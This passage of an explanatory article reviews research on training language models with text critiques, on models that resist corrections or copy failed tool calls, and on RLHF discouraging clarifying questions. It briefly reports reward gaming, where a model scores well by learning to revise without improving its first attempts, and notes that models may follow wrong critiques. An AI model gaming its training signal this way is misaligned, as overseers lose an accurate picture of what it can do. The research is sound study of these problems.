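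The method depends on numbers more than the paper's title suggests. The training objective contains no score, but Luo and colleagues used the critic's scores to choose which comments counted as desirable. For the first stage, they also selected questions that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, which requires knowing the right answers. When the desirable comments included praise for being concise, the answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so they filtered out comments about length. As a result, this version would do little for a user who wants shorter answers.

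OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments, because human feedback is expensive and varies in quality. When it imitated the vague remarks of ordinary users instead of a professional reviewer, average accuracy fell by 2.5 points, which is encouraging for the use of real complaints. But simulated users have no personal preferences and no reason to mislead. The method depends on honest comments, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained this way may learn to follow a critique even when it is wrong.

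### Learning to do without the comment

Users mostly want a good answer the first time, without having to give feedback. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore used critiques only during training. A model attempts a problem, receives a critique and tries again. The simplest approach is to reward both attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning, but a model can do well at this by learning to revise, without improving its first attempts.

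Their first solution trains the model to give the revised answer straight away, without seeing the critique. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on how the revision compares with the model's first attempts:

$$\big(R(y_1) - \bar R_0\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$$

$R(y_1)$ is the reward for the revised answer $y_1$, $\bar R_0$ is the average reward for first attempts at the same problem, and the last factor is the direction that makes $y_1$ more likely as an immediate answer to *x*. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and all four are right after the critique. A common method subtracts the average reward of the revisions, so each revision scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing. Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts instead gives each revision a score of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

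Their second solution keeps the ordinary rewards and also trains the model to predict the critique of each attempt. This helps most when success is rare, because a model that solves only one puzzle in a thousand earns few rewards but gets a critique of every failure.

These are the scores on first attempts for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with no critique available in the test:

| Training | Knights and Knaves (logic) | Binary Matrix (puzzle) | MATH500 |
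|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.1% | 37.6% |
| Rewards, one attempt | 37.3% | 12.5% | 52.6% |
| Rewards, with a critique between attempts | 35.2% | 95.0% | 52.3% |
| Revised answers | 80.2% | 97.6% | 54.8% |
| Predicted critiques | 88.0% | 97.8% | 56.7% |

The simple approach in the third row nearly solved one of these tests but did no better than training on single attempts in the other two. The newer methods improved results greatly on the logic puzzles and modestly on MATH500. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, training on revised answers worked much less well, so the content of the critiques matters.

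Ordinary people's comments may not work as well. The critic was a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the learner. A critique from a model that can solve the puzzle may reveal part of the solution, which a remark like "correct but rude" doesn't.

Predicting comments also failed badly in Luo and colleagues' experiments. A model trained only to write critiques of given answers scored 9.1% on the maths tests, down from 27% before that training. They blame the coarse, lightweight comments they used. Another likely reason is that they replaced training on correct answers with the prediction task, whereas Song and colleagues combined the two.

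Training on revised answers also discards the comment that explains the revision. This is harmless for a logic puzzle, where everyone wants the same solution, but it is a problem when the comment reflects one user's taste, like the request for vegan pasta. Luo and colleagues' method avoids this by keeping the comment in the prompt, but then somebody has to supply one every time.

### Corrections that don't work

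These methods assume that a model can use a good correction. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested this under nearly ideal conditions. Models including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Meta's Llama 4 answered questions from nine datasets. After each wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the correct answer and often a full solution. A filter hid the final answer from the model being tested, which had up to ten attempts at each question.

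The explanations helped a great deal. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%, about 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But all the models levelled off below what they could have achieved by using every valid correction, and on AIME even the best remained 15 to 25 points short. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two wrong options instead of trying the others.

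Jiang and colleagues sorted the errors Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts by cause. They attributed some to bad feedback, but between 63% and 100% to "feedback resistance", depending on the test and the version of the model. Even a high percentage can represent very few questions, because the model may have got most of them right by then. The category includes both cases where a model disregards a correction and cases where it tries to follow the correction but makes another mistake. The second seems likely in a task that applied the rules of hexadecimal multiplication to ordinary numbers, where no model scored above 20%.

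The researchers mostly ruled out the causes they tested. Models' resistance to feedback didn't depend on how confident they had been, how familiar the topic was or how many steps the problem needed, and different models got stuck on different questions. Forcing models to avoid their earlier answers helped but didn't solve the problem.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found one mechanism in much smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When such a model calls a software tool with a wrong argument and receives an error message, both the call and the error normally stay in its prompt for the next attempt. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to choose the failed call from four fixed options. The probability rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it.

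To find out why, he replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had taken place. This splits the change in the log-probability of repeating the call into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{meaning}}$$

The first part is the effect of having the text of the call in the prompt, and the second is the effect of marking that call as a failure. Copying accounted for 83% of the harm. In one of the two settings, the error message made the model less likely to repeat its mistake, but the text of the call had a much stronger effect in the opposite direction.

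Adding an instruction not to repeat the failed call didn't change the model's tendency to repeat it. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting all trace of the failure led to the most repetition, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. The result resembles that of the small model that reproduced code marked "DO NOT USE". Leading models are at least hundreds of times larger, and Gumaan's results don't establish that they have the same problem.

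Recent evidence on larger models is mixed but mostly encouraging. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models up to five attempts at tasks from seven benchmarks, with feedback after each failure. On one set of 28 reasoning tasks, no model solved more than about 14% in five independent attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% in five attempts with feedback. However, some revisions didn't address the feedback, some models resubmitted the same answer, and others fixed the fault but broke something that had worked.

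The models also differed in how well they used feedback, which ordinary test scores don't measure. On 40 programming tasks, the gap between the best and worst models was 11 points without feedback and 52 points when they were given details of the tests they had failed. A developer who chose a model by its score without feedback could therefore easily pick one that handles corrections badly. The feedback in these tasks can include the expected output, which is more than most users would write.

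The content of the feedback also matters. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated English requirements into a formal logic. Their accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points higher when feedback identified the error than when it only told them to try again, and the smallest models gained the most.

A correction can fix a system's behavior without teaching it anything. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes a robot that missed both of its grasps after researchers shifted its workspace. One correction from a person made it succeed again. A vision-language model watched the same video but couldn't supply a working correction, apparently because it misjudged when the robot had missed and by how much. The robot's policy stayed frozen, so a person has to write a new sentence for every new shift or task.

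### Asking before acting

A system can avoid some corrections by asking what the user means before it acts. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages such questions because raters usually judge one reply at a time. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, one of them 60% likely. Guessing the likelier meaning satisfies the user 60% of the time, while a question doesn't yet give the user what they asked for. A rater who sees only that reply may well prefer the guess, even if the whole conversation would have gone better with the question.

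Simply adding examples of questions to the training data can make a model ask unnecessary ones, as with the Google DeepMind model that asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Woodward and colleagues' assistants had to weigh whether each question was worth asking, because it used up some of the game's ten moves and the principal lost points for moving to answer it.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a way to give a chatbot the same incentive, but they leave it to future work and did not train one. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it for any number of turns, and another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Each message would be a move in an assistance game, so asking a question would be worthwhile only if the answer improved the result. For programming, the hidden task could be a set of tests, which would reward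 the assistant for fixing bugs that the user never noticed.

The plan would add language to the assistance game and need little human time, but its success depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one. A language model simulating a user works from a written description of the task and will answer any number of questions. Real users may tire of questions, and the Bluesky interviews suggest that people often don't know in advance what they want. An assistant trained with simulated users could therefore learn to ask too many questions, or questions that real users can't answer.
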